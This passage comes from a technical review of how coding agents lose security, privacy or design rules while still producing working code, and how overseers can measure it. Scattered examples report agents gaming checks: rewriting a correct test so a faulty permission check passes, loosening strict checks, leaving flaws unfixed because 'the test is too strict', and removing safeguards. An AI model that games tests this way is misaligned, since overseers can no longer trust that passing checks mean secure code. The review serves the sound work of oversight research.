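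Much of that difference is arithmetic, because an agent that followed each of eight rules with an independent probability of 70% would follow all eight only about 6% of the time. The 19.0% is also a strict measure, since it counts a low-priority rule as broken even when the agent had to break it to follow a more important one. Impossible rules explain few of the failures, because five engineers who reviewed the constraints from 50 tasks judged 94% of them feasible.

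Claude completed almost as many tasks with the constraints (43.6%) as without them (45.3%). Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) found a much larger effect in *Constraint decay*. They had agents build the same web service for articles and comments with up to three structural requirements: a four-layer architecture, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it. For the eight more capable combinations of agent and model, the average share of behaviour checks passed fell from 78.1% with no requirements to 48.5% with all three.

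The agents in this experiment followed the rules but lost functionality. Of the runs that passed the tests under structural requirements, at most 0.7% broke a requirement. The structural checks were fairly shallow, though, and would accept code that imported the required library and then bypassed it. Some requirements also added work instead of just restricting how to do it. Requiring a PostgreSQL database lowered the score by 19 points on average, while requiring the layered architecture lowered it by 9.

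Both experiments suggest that agents struggle to satisfy functional and structural requirements together. Ordinary tests reveal only the lost functionality, so the overseer needs separate checks for the design rules.

### Executable checks and model judges

Such checks can also help the agent correct its work before delivery. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts the rules in a project's instruction files into checks and sends violations back to the agent for up to five rounds. On 300 tasks, 88.3% of the final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the written rules and 50.3% when a second language model reviewed its patches and gave feedback.

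The comparison is biased towards the executable checks, because the same checks provided the feedback and measured the result. But the agent with these checks fixed 57.3% of the issues, compared with 53.0% for the agent that had only the written rules, so following the rules didn't make its code less likely to work.

Executable checks can cover many rules. Of the 788 checks in Sharma's experiment, 695 were ordinary programs that searched the code for forbidden patterns, blocked certain commands, or examined which modules import which. The other 93 needed a model's judgment. These rules were probably easier to test than most, since a language model compiled them from contributor guides and the settings of existing checking tools. Rules from code reviews more often depend on the purpose of the code.

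The online shop would need both. A program can detect option C by checking whether any code outside the data-access layer imports the database library. A test that blocks an account and reloads the page detects option A. Option B is harder to detect because somebody has to decide whether the other services need customers' addresses. A model judge could compare each service's purpose with the data it receives and flag doubtful cases for a person.

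An executable check gives the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong. People reviewed 384 violations that Sharma's checks had reported in existing code and found that 82.8% were real. Nobody measured how many violations the checks missed. He and colleagues also had to reject some generated tests that enforced requirements the written rule didn't mention. A person should therefore read each check before a project relies on it.

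Model judges are more reliable for some rules than for others. In ANCHOR, which uses both methods, the model judge agreed with the majority of five engineers on 89.4% of sampled items. Kappa was 0.86 for items simple enough for a program to check but 0.69 for the hardest ones, which concerned the order of actions and conflicts between priorities.

The judge tended to be too lenient. In 41% of its disagreements with the engineers, the agent had met only part of a requirement, and the judge often accepted it. In another 19%, the agent had acknowledged a rule in its final report without following it, and the judge was again more lenient. This second kind of error is a particular problem for detecting silent trade-offs. For rules about the code itself, an overseer could reduce it by showing the judge the change but not the agent's report.

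Executable checks also take less time and computation. Feedback took an average of 28 seconds per task with Sharma's checks and 134 seconds with the model reviewer. A model writes each check once, and the project can then run most of them on every change without calling a model again. SWE-Shield's verifier uses three model judgments for each constraint on each patch, or about 11 per issue, which is practical for a handful of relevant rules but not for thousands.

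It is sensible to write an executable check for every rule that allows one and use model judges for the rest, treating their findings as warnings. Even a correct check can flag problems in old code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) examined 184 rules in agents' instruction files about which parts of a project may import which. The code already broke 33 of them when they were written down. An overseer should therefore run each check before and after a change and count only new violations. The projects studied had only 14 new violations in 7,480 commits, so a new one is worth investigating.

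## How often working code from agents is insecure

The shop can check option A by blocking an account, reloading the page and seeing whether the orders still appear. Researchers have run similar attacks on thousands of programs from coding agents. In one recent benchmark, 72% to 82% of each agent's working code was insecure.

Finding that agents' working code is often insecure doesn't show that they traded security for something else. An agent may have left out a protection it could have added without making anything else worse, or it may not know how to write one. Asking for security explicitly and running the same tests again can help distinguish these cases. If the new code is secure and still works, the agent had simply omitted the protection. If it is secure but no longer works, security and functionality may conflict. If it is still insecure, the agent probably lacks the skill or doesn't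 know something about how people will use the software.

### Testing function and security separately

The standard method gives each task two hidden test suites, one functional and one that attacks the running program, for example by uploading a malicious file and checking whether it can write to the server's disk. Let F_k be 1 if the code for task *k* passes the functional suite and 0 if it fails, and let S_k be the same for the security suite. For *N* tasks,

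Functional rate = Σ F_k / *N*

Joint rate = Σ (F_k × S_k) / *N*

The share of working code that is insecure is 1 minus the joint rate divided by the functional rate.

Passing the security suite alone is weak evidence that code is secure, because a program that does nothing is hard to attack. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found this problem while building the tasks for *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They gave each of 762 candidate tasks to a dummy agent that changed nothing and should have failed both suites. In eight tasks it did not fail both, mostly because the service couldn't start without the missing code, so every attack failed. They discarded the scenarios those tasks came from.

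Attacking the program also finds flaws that static analysis misses. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compares the two methods on 28,984 pieces of working code from language models. Static analysis missed 40% of the code that an attack broke, and it flagged 27% of the code that withstood the attack. Some of those flags may have been correct, since a failed attack doesn't prove that the code is secure. Variations on the attacks broke 7.3% of the code that had withstood the originals.

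Early research checked whether generated code was secure, but not whether it worked. For example, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) assessed code from GitHub Copilot by static analysis and manual inspection. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, about 40% of the security-relevant completions were vulnerable.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both suites. Their benchmark, SusVibes, first appeared in December 2025 and has 186 tasks based on features that human programmers had once implemented insecurely. The agent with the highest functional rate, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%, even though its prompt included a general reminder about security.

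One of its failures in SusVibes does look like a trade-off. When an account has no usable password, Django's secure password check runs a fake comparison so that response times don't reveal which usernames exist. The agent's version returned immediately, which was faster but exposed that information. Nobody had asked for speed, though, and the agent may not have known why the slower version existed.

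### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues started from 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 of them public and 35 from companies' own Java code. They made three tasks from each one by removing the surrounding function, the whole file, or a large part of the repository, for a total of 450 tasks in seven languages. The code to replace averaged 155, 1,782 and 4,120 lines, respectively.

The agent received a detailed description of what the missing code should do, with no mention of security, and had one attempt at each task. As with SWE-Gate's tasks, the researchers first confirmed that the vulnerable code passed the functional suite but failed the security suite, and that the repaired code passed both. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which does not change how the code runs, and required this version to fail the security suite. Some older tests had accepted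 such code because they searched its text instead of running it.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

Judging by the tests, no task required giving up security to get working code, because the repaired code passes both suites in every task. At least one of the six models also passed both suites in 198 tasks. All six did so in only 19 tasks, and only one did in 62, so a review by a second model could catch flaws that the first one missed.

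The difference between secure and insecure code can be small. In a task about mounting disks, the code had to run a system command using stored values such as a folder's path. Claude Fable 5 and three other models passed the values as separate arguments. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined them into a single shell command, which allows an attacker to hide a second command inside a path. All six versions passed the functional tests. The safe version was no harder to write, so the flaw looks like an omission rather than a trade-off.

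#### Task size and number of turns

Larger tasks were harder to complete but not consistently less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's functional rate fell from 94.0% on function-sized tasks to 84.7% on repository-sized ones, while its joint rate rose from 20.0% to 30.7%. Wu and colleagues describe the joint rate as flat or rising for every model, but DeepSeek's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. They suggest that an agent filling a gap tends to follow the surrounding structure, which had led to the original flaw, while an agent building a whole module chooses its own checks. This would fit Sun and colleagues' finding that agents copy nearby insecure code. Whatever the explanation, an overseer shouldn't assume that a small edit needs less security testing than a large one.

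Agents that took more turns (steps of reading, editing or running something) didn't write more secure code. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns and had the highest joint rate, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many. For most models, secure and insecure solutions to tasks of the same size also took about the same number of turns. If agents were skipping protections to save effort, the secure solutions would probably take more turns. Turns are a crude measure of effort, but there is no sign of that trade-off in these results.

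### Protections that depend on an unstated policy

The type of weakness made a much bigger difference. The rates below combine all six models.

| Type of weakness | What the protection has to do | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory the program may use | 34.3% |
| Files and paths | Keep file access inside the intended folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop input from running as a command | 23.9% |
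| Deserialization | Refuse harmful objects when loading stored data | 19.0% |
| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Reject invalid or excessive input | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch things for an attacker | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold data that others shouldn't see | 0.7% |

The last two percentages correspond to three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144. Wu and colleagues attribute the order of the percentages to where the necessary information is found. A programmer can see from the code itself that a list may be empty and needs a check, but whether a server may read a certain file for a visitor is a policy that isn't written in the function.

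In one task, the agents had to restore part of the configuration of syft, a tool that lists a program's components. One field held a password. All six models gave it the same settings as the neighbouring fields, so syft printed the password in its logs and in reports that users often publish. Claude Fable 5 ran the tool and reported the visible fields as correct behaviour. The specification may have encouraged these settings by describing this part of the configuration as appearing in the output, but it did not prescribe them. None of the agents mentioned that the value was a password.

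The shop has the same problem with option A. "A blocked account loses access at once" is a policy that an agent can't infer from the code that makes the page load. An overseer who has written the policy down can test it directly, and should prioritize such policies because agents miss them most often.

#### What a one-sentence reminder changed

Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional.

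| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 64.4% → 41.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 67.3% → 54.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 65.8% → 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 55.6% → 51.3% |

For the first three models, the joint rate rose by 15 to 21 points while the functional rate barely changed. These models had therefore omitted many protections that they already had the skill to write without breaking the code. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents usually leave out security because it gets in the way of the task.

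Most of the working code stayed insecure, however. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of security knowledge. That is plausible for DeepSeek, which hardly improved. But scores for information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom for every model, and there the problem may be less a lack of general knowledge than that the agent doesn't know the project's policy. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but rerunning the tests after telling the agent the policy, such as "never print this password", could.

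The researchers also audited 20 failed attempts per model. Kimi-K3 came closest to a deliberate trade-off. When its own tests found a security problem, it sometimes left the problem unfixed on the grounds that "the test is too strict". GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the flaw, and occasionally replaced a strict check with a more lenient one.

More capable models have come out since, but many of the flaws in their code also come from not applying knowledge they have. When Sun and colleagues had models review their own vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the flaw in 64.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%.

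### Does asking for security cost functionality?

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* provides the best direct evidence of a trade-off between security and functionality. The paper reports tests of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 short tasks, five times each, with two prompts. One asked the agent to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified, and the other asked for code that was both functional and secure. With the second prompt, the share of code that passed the security tests rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%.

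Converting the percentages into counts out of 240 runs shows what changed:

| Result | Functional prompt | Security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 208 | 211 |
| Works but is insecure | 18 | 2 |
| Is secure but doesn't work | 1 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 19 |

The security prompt almost eliminated code that worked but was insecure, which ordinary tests do not catch. However, 13 more runs failed the functional tests, where an overseer would notice. Many teams would accept that trade-off, even though the number of fully successful runs hardly changed.

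The evidence is weaker than 240 runs would suggest. With the functional prompt, six tasks failed in all five runs and account for 30 of the 32 unsuccessful runs, so a few tasks could produce the whole difference between the prompts. The prompts also differed in more than security. Only the functional prompt explicitly told the agent to verify its work, so some of the lost functionality could come from less testing.

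The tasks also allowed code to be both functional and secure. The study's own system, which gives the model descriptions of likely weaknesses and tests its code, achieved both in 93.3% of runs on the same 48 tasks. Examples from smaller models suggest why agents do worse. In one task, a program had to store a value from a web request without letting an attacker insert extra lines. One version accepted only a single language code, such as "en-US", so it rejected the lists that browsers normally send. A narrower check for line breaks passed both the functional and the security tests. The trade-off in this case came from a lack of skill in writing the protection.

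Sometimes the functional test is also questionable. *MACGen* (2026) points out that strict access checks can follow best practice and still fail a test that expects different behaviour. Such a failure may show that the project's maintainers need to decide which behaviour they want.

Other studies differ on how much security prompts reduce the number of working solutions. In SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues had the agent choose likely weaknesses from a list before writing any code. Compared with the general reminder, this produced 13 fewer working solutions and only five more that were both working and secure. Telling the agent which weakness to avoid produced three fewer working solutions and six more that were both working and secure. The agent in these tests used Claude 4 Sonnet, a much older model.

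*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports a similar pattern when an agent was given detailed security requirements. The share of its working code that was secure rose from 70% to 83% in one web framework and from 75% to 84% in another, but the number of solutions that were both functional and secure fell from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that a general security reminder raised the share of solutions that were both functional and secure for every agent they tested.

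Asking for security therefore makes working code safer fairly reliably, and the loss of functionality ranges from nothing to about seven points. In all these experiments, the agent gives up functionality after someone asks for security, which is the opposite of a silent trade-off. The results do suggest why an agent might instead give up security for functionality. Each extra check could make the code fail a functional test, so an agent working only to pass those tests may do better without it. None of the experiments shows that agents reason this way.

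#### Why the two benchmarks differ so much

Claude Code wrote secure code in 87% of these runs, compared with 25% for the best agent in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. These runs used CWEval, whose solutions average about ten lines. For the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Wu and colleagues deliberately chose public vulnerabilities with long repairs in large projects. Each of their tasks centres on a mistake that real developers had made, and agents sometimes repeated it from memory. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is also newer than the models in their study, though nobody has run it on both sets of tasks.

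The shop can't tell from either figure how often its own agent will write insecure code, because both benchmarks contain only tasks in which security matters, and much everyday work doesn't involve security. The shop could get a more relevant estimate by writing attack tests for its own login, payment and order pages and running them on a sample of past changes.

### Protections that nobody requested

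Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, looked at which security protections agents add by default. They had each agent build the same web application three times in each of two frameworks, from prompts that described the features but left most security decisions open. They then ran 33 attack tests, of which 25 checked stated requirements, such as rejecting uploads of program files, and eight checked protections that the prompts didn't mention.

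| Unrequested protection | Sessions with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Hiding which email addresses have accounts | 12 |
| Keeping file access inside the intended folder | 12 |
| Handling negative page numbers | 12 |
| Rejecting very weak passwords | 3 |
| Limiting repeated login attempts | 0 |
| Three headers that tell browsers to block certain attacks | 0 |

The missing headers are clearly an oversight, because adding them takes a few lines and would rarely affect the requested features. Limiting login attempts has a small drawback, since it can lock out a customer who keeps mistyping a password, but nothing suggests that the agents considered it. Five static analysis tools, which look for dangerous code rather than missing protections, found no problems in any of the 12 applications.

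The failures on stated requirements look more like a lack of skill. Both agents passed at least 92% of the tests for these requirements in FastAPI, a framework that handles many of the details automatically. In Next.js, where they had to write more themselves, they averaged 73% to 75%, and results varied widely between runs. Two of Claude Code's three Next.js applications accepted program files even though the prompt said to reject them. The study is small and used models from early 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. An overseer should check code most carefully where the framework provides no protection.

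Agents' logs are another source of clues about omissions. *A.S.E 2.0* reports that agents came across the relevant protection elsewhere in the project in only 27% to 36% of runs, because most of their searches were about functionality. Runs in which they saw it were more often secure. *SecureVibe* (2026) likewise found signs of security planning, coding and testing more often with secure solutions than with insecure ones. These are correlations, and easier tasks could explain part of them. Still, a login change is worth a closer look if there is no mention of an attacker in its log.

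### Partial protection

An agent that considers security may still protect only part of the program. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find and repair planted flaws in 353 small projects. The best combination of model and agent software fully repaired 28.33% of them. This measure is strict because each project had at least three flaws and typically six ways to attack it. But the agents knew that security was the task, so inattention to it can't explain the failures, which suggest a lack of skill, particularly in finding every place that needs a repair.

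Of 253 failed repairs, 96 (37.9%) protected some routes to the flaw and left others open. In one project, an agent stopped visitors from reaching files outside the intended folder but left in place a rule that trusted any caller whose name began with "public-", so an unregistered caller named "public-guest" could still read restricted files. Only 24 of the 253 repairs (9.5%) failed mainly because they broke required behaviour.

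This kind of repair can mislead a reviewer because it contains visible security code and may include security tests that pass. In another project, each change to a setting required a number that could be used only once. The agent's test sent the same request twice and confirmed that the program rejected the second. But the program rejected the second request because it referred to an outdated version of the setting. When Luo and colleagues reused the number with the current version, the program accepted the change.

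The shop's test for option A could go wrong in the same way. If the test's login expires before it reloads the page, access will be denied even if the blocked account's permission is still cached. The test should also reload the page with a second account that logged in at the same time and isn't blocked. If that account can still see its orders and the blocked one can't, the block caused the difference.

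## Measuring security before and after a change

A successful attack on the finished code, like a scan, doesn't show that the agent's change made the code insecure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies cases in which an agent's work met the visible criteria but failed on security. The agent had added a new defect in only about 31% of these cases, and in the rest the problem was something it had failed to do.

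To tell these cases apart, an overseer can run each security check before and after the change, as with checks for design rules:

| Before | After | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The protection survived |
| Pass | Fail | Security regression |
| Fail | Pass | Repair |
| Fail | Fail | Old weakness |

The test blocks an account and then reloads the order history. It passes on the shop's old page and fails on option A, so option A is a security regression.

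### Counting regressions check by check

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) counted regressions in cloud configurations, files that describe the servers, storage and permissions a customer wants from a cloud provider. A language model wrote each file from a short description. Checkov, a static analysis tool, tested the file against security rules, and the model received the errors and tried up to five times to fix them. The study covers 5,968 of these repair timelines and tracks 30 security checks.

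The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, chosen in December 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents. Regressions are equally difficult to count with any model.

The difficulty is that one check can apply to several parts of a file. Suppose a file sets up two storage buckets (online containers for data), and Checkov tests whether each is encrypted. If one is and the other isn't, the check has both passed and failed. Let P_i be the set of checks that at least one part of version *i* passes, and F_i the set that at least one part fails. Agyekum and Santos count regressions of a check *c* in two ways:

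Inclusive: *c* is in P_i and in F_(i+1)

Strict: *c* is in P_i but not F_i, and in F_(i+1) but not P_(i+1)

In their example, both buckets pass at first, and one fails after the model restructures the file. The inclusive count includes this regression, but the strict count does not. The second row below shows this example, and the other rows follow from the definitions.

| Buckets before | Buckets after | Did security get weaker? | Inclusive count | Strict count |
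|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | Both fail | Yes | Regression | Regression |
| Both pass | One fails | Yes | Regression | None |
| One fails | Both fail | Yes | Regression | None |
| One fails | The same one fails | No | Regression | None |

The inclusive count found a regression in 823 timelines (13.8%) and the strict count in 194 (3.3%). Agyekum and Santos attribute most of the gap to the counting method and defend 3.3% as the conservative figure. But the strict count leaves out real losses, such as a single bucket left unencrypted. For these 30 checks, the true rate probably lies between the two figures. Neither count includes cases where the model deletes the part of the file that a check applied to, because the check then neither passes nor fails.

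An overseer can avoid the ambiguity by recording a separate result for each check on each bucket. This requires matching the old buckets to the new ones, which gets harder when the agent renames or reorganises them.

An overseer who reviews one change at a time should also look at the rates per edit. The study has only 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions with Checkov results for both, so at least 1,528 timelines had no pair to compare and couldn't show a regression. Of the 4,440 edits, 24.8% caused a regression by the inclusive count and 5.2% by the strict one.

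The choice of count can change which model looks safer. Given relevant security documentation with each task, Mistral regressed in 33% to 41% of timelines by the inclusive count and Gemini in 2% to 5%. By the strict count, neither regressed. Mistral rewrote more of each file, and its files may have contained more cases where a check passed for one part and failed for another.

### What the regressions had in common

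Most regressions occurred when the model reorganised the file. Agyekum and Santos had a program classify each edit that caused a regression:

| Cause | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring: the model added, removed or replaced whole parts | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| Small edits that changed a check's result | 15.5% | 19.9% |
| Deleting a security setting | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Unclassified | 1.9% | 3.5% |

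The program tested for restructuring first, so an edit that reorganised the file and also deleted a security setting counts only as restructuring. Nobody compared its classifications with human judgments. The 79% figure therefore shows what kind of edit accompanied the regressions, but is weaker evidence of what caused them.

Edits with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. The number of checks that appeared, disappeared or changed their result was an even stronger sign, averaging 11.6 for edits with a strict regression and 2.4 for the rest. Part of that gap exists because every strict regression is itself a changed result. Still, a large rewrite in response to a small request is a good reason to look more closely.

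Of the 2,639 regressions in the inclusive count, 36.6% returned to passing later in the same timeline, usually after one more edit. But in 28.5% of timelines, some checks kept switching between passing and failing. An overseer should therefore compare the original version with the agent's final version, and use the versions in between to find where a regression began.

Earlier studies of this kind of repair reported the best score so far, which can never fall. If three versions pass 24, 27 and 25 of the 30 checks, the best score so far is still 27 after the third version, but a project that uses that version gets 25. Each version's own score also hides some regressions, because a rise from 24 to 27 could mean that the model made five failing checks pass and two passing checks fail.

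In the study, the average pass rate fell from 83.4% after the fourth repair to 82.6% after the fifth. The fall may be partly due to which timelines were left, since a timeline ended once its file passed everything. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three repairs, when the pass rate was already 83.1%.

Newer agents still break things that used to work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through chains of requests on the same project. For every model, the most common first failure was breaking existing behaviour, usually something the agent itself had built for an earlier request. These failures were functional, so they don't show whether agents also weaken security.

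### Repeated edits to secure code

Two studies of ordinary code suggest that security can decline over many edits. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java samples in which static analysis and expert review had found no vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o make ten consecutive edits to each sample under each of four types of prompt, with no human corrections between edits.

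| Prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Speed or lower memory use | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

In one sample, GPT-4o responded to the first request for better performance by removing the bounds checks that kept memory access safe, trading security for speed.

Shukla and colleagues report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds of edits. Since the original samples had none, the comparison must be with an earlier round. The figure measures growth in the number of vulnerabilities, so it can't be compared directly with Agyekum and Santos's 13.8%, which is a share of timelines.

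In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java samples and four types of prompt, for a total of 96 chains of ten edits per model. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to the static analysis tool Semgrep. The rates for three other models, counting only serious vulnerabilities, were 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

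They then tested whether a gate, a check that each edit must pass before the next one begins, would prevent the decline. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the first and last versions for losses that Semgrep can't detect, such as a deleted safeguard. The published percentages for GPT-5-Nano correspond to these counts out of 96 chains:

| Gate | Worse according to Semgrep | Worse according to the reviewer |
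|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 12 |
| Tests must pass | 10 | 22 |
| Semgrep must find nothing new | 0 | 20 |
| Both | 0 | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues' full system | 0 | 2 |

With the Semgrep gate, the number of chains with hidden losses rose from 12 (12.5%) to 20 (20.8%). Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites. Their data give this little support, since the total amount of code changed was almost the same with and without the gate, and adding tests to the gate brought the number back to 12. The increase could also be due to chance.

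The evidence that the gate failed to prevent hidden losses is much stronger. Semgrep found no chain that had got worse, while the reviewer found 20. The reviewer can be wrong too, but people confirmed three examples:

- Asked to simplify some code, the model deleted a function that validated users' input. The database queries had a second protection, so the scanner found nothing wrong.
- Asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with code that silently ignored errors.
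- Asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route around the permission check.

Passing functional tests doesn't prevent such losses either. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model MiniMax-2.5 wrote programs that handle web traffic. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests and 42% of the time when it could repair its code to pass them. This result covers one model on one task, but it is consistent with the 22 chains in the table.

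The full system lists a program's safeguards before each edit and rejects an edit that removes an important one. It finds them by name, by typical code patterns, and by tracing which functions stand between a user's input and a sensitive operation. However, it rejected 39% of attempted edits and left some requests unfinished. An overseer could use a less demanding version of the same idea by comparing the lists from before and after an edit and asking about any missing safeguards.

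### What studies of real pull requests count

Several studies have looked for security problems in AIDev, a collection of public pull requests from five coding agents, mostly from the first half of 2025. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, examined "silent" pull requests, which projects accepted or rejected without any comments, though the agent may have described its change fully. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change, and 98.5% of the pull requests caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities detected.

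By contrast, *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) found at least one risky pattern in 38.9% of the pull requests studied. Three other studies of AIDev report rates in between: *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026), and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026). The rates differ largely because the studies count different things.

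| Study | Agents' pull requests | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 4,762 without comments, in Python projects | A net rise or fall in Semgrep findings | 1.5% |
| Kraishan | 7,708 in three programming languages | Any of eight types of risky pattern in the added lines | 2.9% |
| Almukhtar and colleagues | 438 that restructure Python code | More findings than before from Bandit, a security scanner | 4.7% of files |
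| Rabbi and colleagues | 675 about security | A Semgrep finding that wasn't there before | 15.4% |
| Sakib and colleagues | 4,022 that edit sensitive files, such as build scripts | A risky pattern in the added lines, as judged by language models | 38.9% |

In the last study, 82.3% of the findings concerned the supply chain, the outside software that a project relies on. A typical example is a script that installs the latest version of a package, so a compromised release would go straight into the project. The method, described in a poster by Sakib and colleagues, covers only added lines, so it can't show whether the old script did the same thing or detect a protection that the agent removed.

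The study also found 74 real passwords and keys in the code. People had added about two-thirds of them, so an overseer should check who wrote a line before blaming the agent. Reviewers and automated tools had missed 60 of the 74.

It is still unclear whether agents weaken security more often than people do. Kraishan found risky patterns in 4.6% of human pull requests and 2.9% of agent pull requests. But *SWE-chat* (2026), which follows real users' sessions with coding agents, reports that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits. The two studies cover different projects and use different measures, and neither assigned the same tasks to agents and people.

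### Why the number of findings can mislead

A net count subtracts the findings that disappeared from the new ones:

Net change = findings only in the new version − findings only in the old version

If an agent repairs one serious flaw and creates another, the number of serious flaws stays the same. Among Codex's accepted pull requests in Hasan's study, 1.21% introduced one file-handling weakness and 1.10% fixed the same weakness. For Cursor's most common weakness, both figures were 9.80%. Hasan and colleagues checked these cases and thought the match was probably a coincidence. Another possible explanation is that code moved, and the comparison counted the same flaw as fixed in one place and new in another.

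A finding can also disappear without a repair. When Almukhtar and colleagues inspected 100 of the cases with the largest drops in findings, the most common operation they saw was deleting code. For example, Bandit warns about Python's assert statements because Python can be set to skip them. In response to this warning, the agents deleted the assert 16 times and replaced it with a permanent check four times. If a deleted assert was a necessary safeguard, removing it improved the security score but made the code less secure.

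The opposite problem occurs when a change makes an old flaw dangerous. Suppose the shop has an unsafe function that only its staff can use, and the agent builds a public page that calls it. A scanner may report the same flaw in both versions, so comparing the reports shows nothing new. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) covers this case by prompting some of its AI reviewers to look for problems that the change either introduced or made reachable.

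### A procedure for comparing two versions

The following procedure combines methods from these studies, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Choose the right "before" version.** Use the point at which the agent's branch split from the main code, as Rabbi and colleagues did, so that other people's later edits don't count. Run both versions with the same tools, rules and settings.
2. **Run the old tests on the new code.** The agent may have edited the tests. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 faced a faulty permission check that it couldn't edit. It had a note from earlier tasks that said to fix the test instead, so it rewrote a correct test to let an unknown role delete things. The original test would still have failed.
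3. **Run the same attacks on both versions.** An attack that fails on the old version and succeeds on the new one is direct evidence of a regression. *AuraForge* (2026) has a useful rule for such tests, which is that a missing package or a failed connection never counts as evidence about security.
4. **List new and missing scanner findings separately.** Match them by rule and surrounding code, since line numbers shift. For each missing finding, establish whether the agent repaired the flaw, moved it, deleted the code or switched off the warning.
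5. **Compare what the scanner doesn't cover.** Four kinds of change deserve their own comparison.

| Kind of change | What to compare | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Removed checks | Validation, permission checks and error handling on the way to each sensitive operation | A check that is gone, that nothing calls any more, or that runs less often |
| New dependencies | The full list of installed packages, including those that other packages bring in | A new package, a new source, or a version that is no longer fixed |
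| Widened permissions | Who can do what to which data | Any access that the old version refused |
| Changed defaults | The settings in force when nobody sets anything | Encryption turned off, debugging turned on, or longer logins |

Permissions are easiest to compare as sets. Let A(*x*) be the set of all combinations of person or service, action and data that version *x* allows. For the agent's change *a* and the previous version *r*, the new access is

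A(*a*) \ A(*r*)

which means everything in A(*a*) that isn't in A(*r*). Each item should have a reason in the request. Under option B, the set would contain other services reading customers' addresses, which nobody requested.

Checking default settings requires comparing the running software, because defaults can change without a visible edit. If the agent upgrades a login library to a version that keeps people logged in for a month by default, the shop's own code may look the same. Starting both versions of the software without custom settings and printing the values in use would reveal the difference.

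Option A shows why using more than one comparison helps. The permission check is still in the code and the page still calls it, so a search for deleted checks would miss the loss. A record of how often each check runs would reveal it.

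## Detecting a loss of privacy

Option B would pass every security test in the shop's test suite, but it lets services read customer addresses they don't need. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, warns that risks to people can come from processing an organisation has authorised, as well as from breaches. Security tests check for breaches, so an overseer needs another way to check what the software does with personal data when it works as designed.

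Developers often confuse privacy with security. *PrivDev* (Bernbeck, Ramalho and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 88 Brazilian developers in which most did so. Of the teams that handled privacy ad hoc, about 90% used no privacy tools.

### What counts as too much

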